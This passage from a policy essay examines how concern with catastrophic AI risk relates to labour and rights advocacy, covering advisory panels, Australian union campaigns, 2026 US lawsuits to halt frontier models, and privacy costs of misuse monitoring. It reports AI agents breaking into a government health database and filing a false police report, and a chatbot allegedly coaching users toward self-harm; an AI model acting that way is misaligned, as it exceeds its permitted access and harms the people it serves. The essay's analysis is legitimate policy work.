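There is less evidence that attention to catastrophic risk diverts money from workers and rights. Sunak announced £100 million for a frontier AI taskforce, but nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to labour inspectors or equality bodies. Marsh noted that technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in one year, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups spent roughly €2 million a year on AI advocacy. This shows how much more money companies have, but most of their lobbying was not about catastrophic risk.

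### Who advises on frontier rules

The claim about expertise has more support. Governments have repeatedly asked scientists, security specialists and developers to advise on frontier models, but have seldom asked unions. The UN's scientific panel reserves no seats for workers or employers. All four civil society groups that signed the Paris declaration in 2026 work on AI safety or international policy. Two computing researchers and a former state supreme court judge led the group that advised California's governor, and the group's report excluded labour from its scope.

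The EU's AI Act separates technical advice from wider representation. Its scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. Its advisory forum can give opinions and recommendations but cannot issue these alerts. The EU's fundamental rights agency has a permanent seat on the forum, and unions can sit on it as part of civil society. A union that learned of the same hiring fault in 300 workplaces could raise it at the forum but would need the panel or a regulator to act on it.

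Some of this reliance on specialists is reasonable. Most union officials cannot judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, and most biologists cannot either without access to the model. But how much risk to accept and who should bear it are not technical questions. A panel could leave the testing to scientists and let workers' and patients' representatives vote on which harms to test for.

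Attention to catastrophic risk is probably not the main reason companies have so much influence. They also had better access than civil society when the EU's drafters were dealing with copyright and discrimination. Companies own the models and know most about them, so regulators would need their help with almost any subject. But a frontier agenda makes it easier to leave unions out, because officials can say the meeting is not about work.

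Canada has invited unions to a separate forum. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) says it told a federal council on labour and AI that workers needed transparency, consultation and strong legal protection. A council of this kind lets unions raise concerns about AI at work but gives them no say in how the government regulates frontier developers.

### Safety, labour and rights groups in 2026

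By 2026, some unions and human rights bodies were using the risk of losing control of AI in their own arguments. Australia's union leader, Melissa Donnelly, cited it when she called for licensing AI models, and Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed banning systems that can evade human control.

Australian unions are pursuing safety and workplace rules together. Donnelly told a parliamentary inquiry that existing law did not adequately protect workers from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) welcomed the government's promise of mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator to enforce them (ACTU, *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*). A separate review of workplace safety law proposed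 new protections from AI and surveillance (ACTU, 2026, *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*). If both become law, Australia will be a strong counterexample to the crowding-out claim.

In the United States, consumer and child safety groups have gone to court over catastrophic risk. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

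The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which means harming public health or people's use of their property. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes warnings from company leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

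The judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a law that mostly deals with business conduct such as false advertising. Past break-ins are strong evidence of harm, but the companies could argue that better containment would prevent further break-ins without stopping all development. The law also does not provide damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone a model had harmed.

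The plaintiffs claim that AI's dangers forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They had a legal reason to make this claim, which weakens it as evidence of crowding out. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and California's courts count staff time spent countering a harmful practice as such a loss. The plaintiffs also blame the diversion on the companies' conduct, not on other people's warnings about catastrophe.

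American states have raised individual and catastrophic harms in the same lawsuits. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida, which accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, has asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight.

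None of the plaintiffs in the San Francisco case is a union. Stopping a model would affect some workers differently from others. Claims handlers might keep their jobs for longer, while electricians who build data centres and labellers in Nairobi could lose work. Members of an alliance may therefore agree on stopping a model but disagree about who should bear the losses.

### Where safety measures conflict with rights

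Some measures to prevent catastrophe put rights at risk, even when everyone involved wants both to prevent catastrophe and to protect rights. For example, a developer may scan users' conversations to find people seeking help with weapons. Suppose a model has 50 million users, 20 of whom want to build a biological weapon. The software catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 0.02% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Staff would then read these innocent people's conversations, some of which may discuss an illness or a plan to start a union.

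A second automated check could reduce the intrusion. If it cleared 98% of the innocent people but missed two of the 18 attackers, staff would read about 200 innocent people's conversations and find 16 attackers. A court applying the proportionality test might still decide that the gain in privacy doesn't justify missing two more potential mass murderers. The developer could then protect privacy in other ways, for instance by deleting wrongly flagged conversations quickly and never passing them to a user's employer.

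Laboratories also monitor their own staff, because an employee could steal a model or help someone else steal it. Managers could use the same access logs that identify a thief to identify an engineer who copied test results to show a regulator. A company could require an independent person's approval before managers search the logs, and exclude reports to regulators from those searches. These rules would slow some investigations, so they would need an exception for a theft in progress.

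Secrecy can hurt workers who need information. A developer has good reason to hide how its model detects dangerous requests, since publishing this would help attackers avoid detection. It has much less reason to hide how often the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants, or which data the model uses to score warehouse staff. Companies may still cite security to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment.

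In a few cases, information that would help a worker would also help an attacker. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to detect staff who steal customers' money, and the system wrongly accuses a cashier. She needs to know what triggered the alert, but a full explanation would show a real thief how to avoid detection. The bank could give her the transactions that were flagged and let an independent expert examine the detection rules on her behalf. She would still have less chance to defend herself than if a colleague had accused her, because she would have to trust the expert's account of rules she could not see.
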